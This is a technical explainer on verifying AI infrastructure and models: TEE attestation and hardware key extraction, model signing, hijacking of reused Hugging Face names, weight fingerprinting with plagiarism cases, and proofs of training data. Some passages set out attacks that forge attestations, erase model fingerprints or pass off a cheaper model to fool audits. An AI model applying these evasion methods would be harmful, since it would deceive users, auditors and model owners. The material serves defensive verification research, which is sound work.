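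The makers set this limit before the attacks appeared, and it makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a company it trusts to guard the building. But many customers use TEEs because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain networks that let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation. In those networks, the possible attacker owns the server and so has physical access to it. The people behind some of these networks had argued that physical attacks were feasible only in a laboratory with expensive equipment, but that argument no longer holds.

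The promise is ambiguous even for cloud services. KU Leuven describes these technologies as designed to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself", yet a cloud provider can open its own servers at any time. The makers' documentation is accurate, but the attestation doesn't state the condition it sets. A verifier sees a valid signature and the word "UpToDate", with no indication that both are much weaker evidence if the owner is dishonest. Many people similarly read too much into the TanStack packages' valid provenance.

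### Later fixes and a software attack on AMD

As of September 2026, no hardware fix was in sight, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls waiting for one unrealistic. Intel's older SGX for personal computers used stronger encryption that resisted this kind of attack, but Intel dropped it on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues think that combining the stronger encryption with that much memory needs further research.

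Software flaws are easier to fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for example, lists firmware updates from November 2025 to January 2026 for several generations of its server processors. A customer can look for the new version number in the attestation, as long as the owner can't falsify it.

In May 2026 Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, an owner can. AMD derives the processor's signing keys from a secret root seed. In simplified form, the seed $s_v$ for firmware version $v$ gives the seed for the version before it:

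$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Someone who breaks into old firmware can't reverse the hash function $H$ to compute the keys of newer versions. But the chain starts from the root seed, so anyone who has the seed can compute every key. Shen and Qin extracted the seed with software alone, which let them forge valid reports for any firmware version.

Their attack has two parts. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and says it is not possible on modern firmware. AMD told the researchers that its internal expert saw no need to act on the second part, because it depends on the first. This answer doesn't address the attacker Shen and Qin assume, who can reinstall old firmware, as a server's owner can. A customer can't rely on the attestation to reveal the old firmware, because the attacker can forge the attestation.

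TEEs are supposed to protect against this attack, since the attacker needs full control of the server's software and firmware but never has to open the case. The attack also weakens the argument that a guarded building is enough. However, the published result covers only Milan, so customers can refuse attestations from that generation.

### Proving where a machine stands

If a server's owner can defeat its hardware protections, a verifier can ask for evidence of who the owner is. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation that runs its own servers reads each server's chip ID from evidence signed by the processor's maker, then issues a certificate for that ID. The verifier carries out the usual attestation and also checks that the chip ID in the attestation matches one of the organisation's certificates.

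This check works even against an attacker with an extracted key. They can forge $q$ and $e$, but they can't make Intel sign a new $c$, so their forged reports still carry the chip ID of the server the key came from. The trusted organisation has issued no certificate for that server. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

Intel now ships a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which covers only its own processors. AMD lets cloud providers sign attestations with keys that identify the provider, but apparently doesn't offer this to other organisations. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm chips, but it is still a prototype, and Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator.

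Rezabek and colleagues use a second security chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), for which the cloud provider issues a certificate. Their verifier checks that the TPM's report and the processor's report describe the same machine. This check is meant to catch an owner who runs the software at home and forwards the verifier's TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. Most of the team work at Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, so they have a direct interest in a solution.

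Their proof that the design prevents such substitutions assumes that the attacker can't forge the hardware's signatures. TEE.fail made such forgery possible, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who already has an extracted key. The TPM reports also take 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to Sakurai. Matching chip IDs seems the better first step, since it is faster and still works after a key is stolen.

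Neither method helps if someone extracted the key before the server reached the data centre. The certificate would then be correct about the server's location and owner, but a copy of the server's key would be elsewhere. Both papers exclude this case from their guarantees. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset a server's identity when they install it, which Intel's processors allow. An organisation also has to revoke the certificate when it sells a server, or others will still trust the server under its next owner.

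Cloud providers have been slow to supply such evidence. The post from Ritual reports that Microsoft's Azure signed a statement that a machine was running in its cloud, but Google's standard TDX service had no equivalent. Google publishes the start-up software for its protected machines, and the post describes running it in a basement and obtaining an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

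The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project from the paper, offers evidence when the operator can't or won't sign. Its members verify in person that a particular provider has a particular chip, then record this in a shared register. A majority must approve each addition. Like the witnesses for certificate logs, this spreads trust over several organisations. But sending people to inspect every processor is slow, and when the post appeared, outsiders could not yet search the register.

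### Limiting who may join

The WireTap paper advised networks not to let arbitrary participants run trusted nodes. Secret Network replied that its users' data and funds were safe and that the vulnerability was Intel's. It has since let servers on Azure join without individual approval, while other servers must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

Phala said that WireTap did not affect its network because Phala restricts who may hold the master key. It also announced that it would move away from SGX. The restriction was more useful than the move, since a network gains little by switching from SGX to TDX, Intel's other TEE. TEE.fail broke TDX as well, including the protection of applications built with Phala's dstack.

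According to Ritual's post, every network that published a response either already restricted membership or began to do so, rather than admitting anyone with a valid attestation. This is strong evidence that people with money at stake now consider attestation insufficient on its own. These networks wanted TEEs so that strangers could take part without anyone's permission, but whoever keeps the list of members can now shut people out.

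### Seals and new chips

An attacker has to open the server to install an interposer, so a tamper-evident case could expose the attack. According to Sakurai, the evidence that the Proof of Cloud Alliance might use includes tamper-evident radio tags. A seal is useful only if someone other than the server's owner checks it. In a shared data centre, a customer's inspector could check it on regular visits. A remote verifier would need a seal that reports its own state with a key the owner can't extract, which brings back the original problem of keeping a key from the hardware's owner. A broken seal also reveals an attack only afterwards, when the attacker may already have the key.

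New chips could make the key itself harder to steal. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which the post from Ritual describes, is researching open designs that outsiders could inspect. In one of its projects, the chip regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. That project is due to take four years. The post's author considers the initiative the only path to networks that anyone can join.

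A safer signing key would solve only part of the problem, because the attack on Secret Network's validator took a secret directly from protected memory without attacking Intel's attestation keys. New chips would also need memory encryption that withstands an interposer.

### When a TEE still helps

Some attackers can't attach a circuit board to the server, such as a remote intruder who takes over its operating system, a dishonest administrator in another city, or another customer on the same machine. Against them, a TEE still keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory and the attestation key out of reach, as long as the processor has no software flaw like Milan's. Large data centres have guards, biometric locks and cameras, so few of the people who can control a server's software can also open its case.

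A reader of Ritual's post asked whether its advice came down to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. To a large extent it does, and the author replied that these companies can offer physical custody today. But with a TEE, a customer who trusts a provider to guard its buildings doesn't also have to trust every employee who has a password.

The provider may still have to obey a government. The author worries about secret legal orders and thinks Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys of the processors they sell, which would make them targets too. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google and takes a more modest view of its purpose, which she describes as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

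Attestation alone now offers little assurance when the server's owner is the suspected attacker. The cost of the equipment may deter an operator who would gain a few hundred dollars by cheating, but it is too low to deter one who could read a rival's trades or a company's unreleased AI model. A verifier who suspects the owner needs at least a chip ID that a trusted organisation has certified. The same applies to proposals to use TEEs to certify how a company trained a model, since the company usually owns or controls the machines.

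## Tracing model weights that have been altered or renamed

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Many companies publish these weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model a little further, rename it and present it as their own work. The developer's signature on the original files can't reveal this, so researchers also look for traits of the model that survive such changes.

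### What a model signature covers

Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights". A programmer may spot a malicious line in source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Users need another method to check that a downloaded model is the one its developer released.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for this, led by engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. According to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, it can sign models of any format and size. Nvidia, which signs its own models this way, explains that the signer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole list. For a model with files $f_1$ to $f_n$, the signature is, in simplified form,

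$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(\mathrm{hash}(f_1), \dots, \mathrm{hash}(f_n)\big).$$

The signed files include the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so an attacker can't swap only the tokenizer undetected. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that users check a model by running the tool on the downloaded files and naming the signer they expect. The signer can use a company certificate, a plain key pair, or Sigstore, which npm packages also rely on. HiddenLayer says Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the signing format.

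Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches. Converting the weights to a more compact number format has the same effect. A fine-tuned copy and a model trained from scratch both fail the check, so the signature can't be used to tell them apart.

Someone who renames a copied model can also sign it with their own key, just as a dishonest editor can start a new provenance chain. A user who checks that signature learns who released the files but not where the weights came from. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out to build towards tamper-proof records about models. Developers can name the parent model in signed metadata, but a dishonest developer can leave it out.

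### Reused account names

Many programs fetch a model by name without checking a signature. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, that name consists of the owner's account name and the model's title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the old title.

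The risk is harder to notice if the owner first transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If a stranger later registers the abandoned account name, the redirection stops and those programs receive the stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed. Both services then ran the researchers' code. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, but they report no real attacks. After they told Google in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared. In September they wrote that the risk still existed.

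They advise developers to request one exact version of a model, keep a copy in storage they control, and search their code for abandoned names. A signature check would also help if the user expects a particular signer and doesn't accept whoever now holds the account.

### Three kinds of fingerprint

Pinning and signing protect people who want the original model. To recognise a model derived from it, researchers compare the two models' weights, test for secret answers that the developer planted, or compare the models' ordinary outputs. They call all three methods fingerprinting, although planting answers changes the model and the other two methods don't.

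| Fingerprint | Access it needs | Ordinary changes | What limits false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of weights | Both models' weights | Can survive long fine-tuning | Comparison with shuffled copies or unrelated models |
| Planted answers | Permission to ask the suspect questions | Survival varies greatly by scheme | Unrelated models rarely give the secret answers |
| Comparison of outputs | Answers from both models | Fine-tuning can hide a relationship | Tests on known models, if the set includes the right one |

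**Weights.** Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to calculate how often a weight comparison would raise a false alarm. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order has no meaning. Training starts from random numbers and normally treats all the units alike, so any other order would have been just as likely. The researchers shuffle the units of the original model to make $T$ copies and measure how similar each copy is to the suspect. If $s_0$ is the similarity of the unshuffled original and $s_t$ that of copy number $t$, then, in simplified form,

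$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } s_t \ge s_0}{T+1}.$$

If the suspect is unrelated, the original's order has no special significance, so $s_0$ is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the suspect descends from the original, its units are still in the original's order, and $s_0$ ranks first. With 99 copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 1%. A faster version of the test, which matches the units directly, gave $p$ values around $10^{-308}$, the smallest number the software could represent.

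Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture, or 210 pairs, and their test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train its parent, Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starting weights, and the test did not classify them as related.

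A 1% threshold would produce one or two false matches on average among the 141 unrelated pairs, so anyone who compares a suspect model with many others needs a stricter threshold.

The guarantee is better at preventing false accusations than at detecting copies. It holds even if nobody trusts the suspect model's developer, but someone can evade the exact test by rearranging a copy's internal structure without changing its output. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version that first aligns the two models. It also works across different architectures, and it still recognised a copy after they had retrained single layers from scratch. Its false-alarm rate looked right on the 141 unrelated pairs, but they have no proof that this will always hold.

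A positive result means only that two models aren't independent. Both may derive from a third model, and the test doesn't show which came first or whether anyone had permission to reuse the weights. The test also classifies a model trained only on another model's outputs as independent.

**Planted answers.** The developer trains the model to give particular answers to secret questions, then puts those questions to a suspect. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 16 questions and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each secret answer. The probability of at least three matches is

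$$\sum_{i=3}^{16} \binom{16}{i}\, 0.01^i\, 0.99^{16-i} \approx 0.05\%,$$

or about 1 in 2,000. The developer doesn't need every answer to survive, but has to fix the required number before the test.

Ordinary changes to a model can erase the fixed answers used to identify it. According to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), fine-tuning a model, compressing it, merging it with another or changing its system prompt can weaken existing fingerprinting schemes. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compared two older designs with a new one that plants a statistical pattern instead of fixed answers. After light fine-tuning on chat data, both older fingerprints disappeared from two small models. On a larger model, the better of the two older fingerprints kept 40% of its answers. The new design passed every test, but its designers chose the tests.

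A fingerprint can also support a false claim of ownership. *iSeal* (2025) points out that if a fingerprint is a natural trait of the weights, anyone who has the weights can measure it and claim the model. *SELF* (2025) raises a similar objection to two earlier methods, HuRef and REEF. If the fingerprint is instead a set of planted answers to secret questions, a thief can add some to the copy but not to the developer's original. A judge who tests both models should find the developer's answers in each and the thief's only in the copy. A developer could strengthen the case by depositing a timestamped hash of the questions before release.

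Comparing two models' answers to ordinary questions needs no preparation, but it is weaker evidence of copying. Zhu and colleagues measured how far models' predictions differed and found that CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, was further from its parent than two unrelated models were. Tools that choose the best match from a list can also name the wrong model if the right one isn't listed. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a new method, warns that similar responses alone can't establish copied weights or a licence violation. It recommends using them to start an investigation and says that accused developers need a way to contest the result.

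### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In late May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students launched Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. Within days, social media users noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, by the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported that some variables had new names but the tokenizer was the same, including special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had defined.

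The most telling evidence that Llama3-V was copied from MiniCPM was that it could read characters from ancient bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. MiniCPM's developers had spent months scanning and labelling these characters by hand. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua told Xinhua his team had never published the data. The private data therefore served as an unintended fingerprint for the model.

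The two students apologised on 3 June and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). The team also withdrew the model. A weight test might have added little, because both models appear, from their names, to build on Meta's Llama 3, and two models built separately from Llama 3 would also fail a test of independence.

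### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, a group using the name HonestAGI accused the company of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) had measured how widely the weights varied in four parts of each layer and compared between models how these measurements changed from the first layer to the last. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models in their wider comparison fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

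Huawei denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). But zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost that Huawei's published code still contained copyright notices from Alibaba's Qwen team. These notices show that Huawei reused code, which it acknowledged, but they don't show whether it also reused Qwen's weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) also lists a press report in which a former employee claimed that Pangu had reused parts of Qwen.

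No public finding seems to have settled the dispute. Yoon and colleagues tested their method on models with a known parent and found that they closely resembled it, but this doesn't show how often unrelated models look alike. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, some of them related, which is too few to estimate how often unrelated models would reach a correlation of 0.927 by chance. The comparison also reduces each part of a layer to a single number, so models with similar designs and training methods might produce similar curves. The accusation may be true, but a correlation of 0.927 doesn't mean a 92.7% probability of copying.

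A later Korean case shows how misleading a high score can be. In January 2026 the head of the company Sionic AI accused its competitor Upstage of deriving Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. According to KoreaTechDesk, he relied on a 96.8% similarity between weights that the models use to rescale signals within each layer. Upstage held a public meeting to show its evidence. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then explained that such weights are mostly positive and close together in many models, which makes even unrelated models look similar. If two unrelated sets of weights both have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, their expected similarity by this measure is roughly

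$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+s^2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$, this is 0.99. Yoon and colleagues avoided this error by subtracting the average first, but their result also has to be compared with a large set of unrelated models. *modelDNA* (2026) includes that comparison in its test. Its evaluation compares each suspect with eight possible parents and includes 107 wrong pairs chosen to be difficult. The tool gives no verdict in some cases, including compressed copies.

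### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user of X found references to Kimi in the product (Çelebi, 2026, *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5*). Cursor then confirmed the connection, and Lee Robinson, one of its vice-presidents, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base (eWeek, 2026, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*).

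Moonshot, Kimi's developer, did not object. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), congratulated Cursor and described its access to Kimi as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". A fingerprint could have given the public the missing fact about the model's origin, but it could not have shown that Moonshot had given permission.

The inquiries that led to admissions from the Stanford students and Cursor began with traces they had overlooked. Someone who intends to hide a copy would look for those traces first, so these cases provide little evidence about how well fingerprints work against a careful adversary.

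### Ten schemes against a hostile host

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested fingerprints against an attacker who runs a stolen model as an online service and can change both the model and its answers. The owner can only send the model questions. The attacker knows how the fingerprint scheme works but not its secrets, and has no equally good model to use instead.

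The researchers attacked ten schemes on models with about one to eight billion weights. Under the best attacks, the owner's check failed on 100% of the secret questions for eight schemes, 94% for one and 65% for the other. The models usually lost less than 10% of their performance on standard tests, so ordinary users might not have noticed.

Some of the attack's perfect scores depend on a strict check that accepts only answers beginning with the exact secret text. When the owner accepted the text anywhere in the response, the attack's success rate fell to 95% for one scheme and about 90% for another. The first scheme used 128 questions, so about six answers would still have contained the secret text. An unrelated model would almost never produce six randomly chosen words by chance, so the owner might still have won the case.

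The 65% result leaves even more evidence. That scheme plants a statistical pattern and tests for it on each question, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An owner who asked 100 questions would expect about 35 matches from the stolen model and one from an unrelated model. Nasery and colleagues agree that more questions strengthen the evidence, but warn that the attacker might learn which topic triggers the pattern and refuse to answer questions about it. They consider this approach promising.

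They recommend that secret questions look like ordinary ones, that the planted answers don't stand out in the model's internal probabilities, and that checks don't require an exact text match. Each fingerprint should also be independent of the others, so that finding one doesn't expose the rest. They did not test fingerprints based on weights.

### Designs from 2026

Several newer schemes follow parts of this advice. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to use certain sentence structures when it writes about a chosen subject, then checks for those structures by asking natural questions. It assumes that the attacker knows the general method but not the structures, questions or detector settings.

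*From Bits to Beliefs* stores an identity in the model's answers to ordinary questions and protects it with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the owner can recover the identity from damaged answers. In the simplest such code, the developer stores each bit five times and the majority decides. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is

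$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%.$$

Five copies protect well against the scattered damage that fine-tuning causes, but less well against an attacker who finds what the copies have in common and damages all of them.

The attacker sees every question that reaches the service, so they can learn the owner's questions. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested what happens when half the fingerprints leak. With enough training, the attacker could erase the leaked fingerprints completely, but this did not reliably erase the others. An owner should therefore reserve some questions for a court or an independent examiner.

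An attacker may also try to defeat output comparisons by making one model pass as another. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) showed that a provider could fool four different auditing methods this way. The tests covered three model families but not the largest models. A customer who pays for an expensive model could receive a cheaper one that passes the audit, and an attacker might also forge a fingerprint to blame an innocent developer.

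Comparing weights avoids the problem of disguised answers, but a company that keeps its model private has to hand over the weights first, and it could submit a different model from the one it serves. An examiner would have to confirm that the submitted weights produce the service's answers, or rely on attestation from the company's own servers.

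## Proving what a model was trained on

Comparing weights can show that one model descends from another, but not which documents either model was trained on. An author may want to know whether a company used her books, and a regulator may want to know whether it used banned material. The attacker may be the trainer, who controls the whole training run and may have something to hide, or a data supplier who plants harmful documents in an honest trainer's collection.

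### What a signed list of data leaves out

A trainer can hash every document in the training data and sign the list of hashes. This commits the trainer to the set of documents it declared. An author can check whether a particular text is on the list, and the trainer can't later remove that text without detection.

A signed list of training documents doesn't show that the trainer used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives the example of a developer who trains a model on privately scraped data and then on the trust's data. If the developer then signs a list of the trust's documents, every entry is true, but the private data is missing. To catch this, a verifier needs evidence about the training run.

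### Proof-of-learning

Training is a long series of small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of data $D_t$, works out how the model's error depends on its weights $W$, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, g(W_{t-1}, D_t)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trainers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, along with a record of the batches and settings. A verifier can load one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

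The main purpose was to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but not the training steps that produced them, and Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a plausible sequence of steps would take at least as much computing as training the model.

The verifier can't insist on an exact match. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding errors differ, so even an honest repeat ends with slightly different weights. The verifier therefore accepts the repeated weights $W'$ if they are close enough to the recorded ones:

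$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert < \delta$$

Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forged proofs that took less computing to produce than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier could easily block those forgeries by choosing different settings, but they then produced forgeries that took much less computing and worked across settings. The least demanding one took less computing per recorded update than running the model once. The team included all seven people who first proposed proof-of-learning, so its findings are hard to dismiss as a rival's.

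Fang and colleagues blame the fixed tolerance $\delta$, which can let false updates pass, and the practice of checking only the largest updates, which lets a forger influence what the verifier examines. Lowering $\delta$ would make honest runs fail. A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update stopped every known attack in their tests on small image models, but they can't prove that it would stop new ones.

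### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning addresses forgers who want to use less computation than an honest trainer, but a company hiding its data might be willing to use more. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data. The verifier should reject a false account of the data no matter how much computation the trainer puts into it, within feasible limits.

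In their design, the trainer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The trainer also has to derive a random seed from the data itself. For documents $d_1$ to $d_n$, the seed is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1), \dots, H(d_n),\ r\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $r$ is a short number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure turns $s$ into both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document gives a completely different order, so a trainer can't finish a run and then look for a more respectable dataset that fits the checkpoints. The fixed starting weights also rule out the data trust's example, because the developer can't begin with a model that has already learned from private data.

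Re-running the training is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper first test. Models do unusually well for a while on text they have just seen. The researchers measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the trainer's account is true, $M$ should on average peak at the first checkpoint after the model saw the document. Testing 1% of the data this way costs about 1.3% as much as the original training. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, the test exposed records stitched together from two different runs and checkpoints that no training had produced.

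But the verifier can't run this test on undeclared documents because it doesn't have them, so it has to look for their effect on the weights. When the researchers secretly added code amounting to 5% of one segment (the training between two checkpoints), the weights moved further than usual, and re-running the training on the declared data gave a clearly different result.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, since both may involve only a few documents. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because that data doesn't exist yet when the trainer has to compute the seed. That gap matters more now than in 2023 because companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

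### How many segments to check

A verifier who can afford to re-run only some segments should choose them at random, after the trainer has handed over the record. If $F$ of $N$ segments are false and the verifier checks $n$, the probability of checking at least one false segment is

$$1 - \binom{N-F}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one with 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
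|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | About 260 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

Checking a sample of training segments works well against a trainer who cheated throughout the run, but it can easily miss a single instance of cheating. The verifier can also look for segments in which the weights changed by an unusual amount, though a small addition to the training data may not stand out.

The table assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs, which is doubtful because the check allows for hardware noise. If the verifier recognised only half of them, 100 checks would catch a trainer who had falsified ten segments about 40% of the time instead of 65%. A forgery that fits entirely within the tolerance would pass even if the verifier checked all 1,000 segments.

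### Certificates written during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check the run during training. At every step, a program on the trainer's machine adds a hash of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights to a signed hash chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps. A verifier who later receives this certificate can ask whether a given document was or wasn't part of the training.

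In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, a run with the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. If a trainer slipped undeclared documents into 250 different steps, the chance of the program repeating at least one of those steps would be

$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%.$$

If all the documents went into a single step, the chance would be 1%.

The weak point is the program that writes the certificate, because it runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it, which they call an engineering assumption. Researchers have extracted keys from processors designed to protect them, so relying on scrambled software against a company with a lot to hide would be unwise. The certificates seem better suited to their original purpose of letting researchers compare published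 results without repeating each other's training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trainer can use such a proof to show that it correctly trained a model on a committed dataset, while keeping the model and the data secret. The trainer commits to a dataset by publishing a short code, much like a hash, that fixes the data without disclosing it.

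To make the proof, the trainer rewrites the training step as a very large set of equations. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck for proving such sums. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the trainer must answer consistently, and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of $2^{30}$ terms, or about a billion, therefore takes 30 rounds, and a trainer who cheats will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For operations that are hard to write as sums, the trainer proves that each result appears in a fixed table.

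With this method, the verifier doesn't have to re-run anything or allow for hardware noise. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which a trainer who swaps in a document from outside the permitted data, skips an update or changes a setting has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. The largest models in Xia and colleagues' survey of training proofs have 13 billion weights, and those proofs cover a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one training step took two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove. Proofs that cover all of a model's weights have been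 limited to much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image model.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. Although the paper's title refers to a "proof of training", the method shows only how well the model performs, not which data it was trained on.

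Fine-tuning proofs treat the original model as given, so they don't show where its 13 billion weights came from. Existing systems also replace the processor's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, add that a trainer who writes all the commitments could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. They propose that an auditor install devices on the network cables between the trainer's machines to record hashes of the traffic. The verifier could then compare the trainer's commitments with a record that the trainer didn't write. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype is about three years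 away. The estimate seems optimistic, since they list 13 unsolved problems and have not yet measured the system at that scale. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network devices, but proposes that verifiers re-run randomly chosen work in a facility with no outside connections. Zero-knowledge proofs are a fallback in case they mature. Putting re-running ahead of zero-knowledge proofs looks more realistic for large models, although both sides would have to trust the facility.

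Even a perfect proof would show only that a committed dataset produced a committed model. If the trainer listed a file of another company's chatbot answers as "text written by contractors", the proof would still be valid.

### Membership inference and planted text

Outsiders usually have no access to training records and can only query the finished model. Membership inference is the attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. Models tend to predict text they were trained on better than other text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

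Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that this clue can't support an accusation against a commercial model. A judge would need to know how often the test wrongly implicates a developer who didn't use the text. To measure that, the accuser would have to train the same model again without the text, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data and could hardly afford the training. Some researchers instead compare the text with newer ones that the model can't have been trained on, but a model from 2022 will predict a 2023 news report poorly whether or not it was trained on older reports from the same newspaper.

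The tests can also be misled by similar documents. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that they often misclassify data that closely resembles the training data as part of it. A test might therefore indicate that a model was trained on a news article when it was trained only on another outlet's version.

An author can get much better evidence by adding something random before publication. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that puts a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, the publisher ranks all the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model learned nothing from the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so with $N$ possible numbers

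$$\Pr[\text{real number ranks in the top } k] \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

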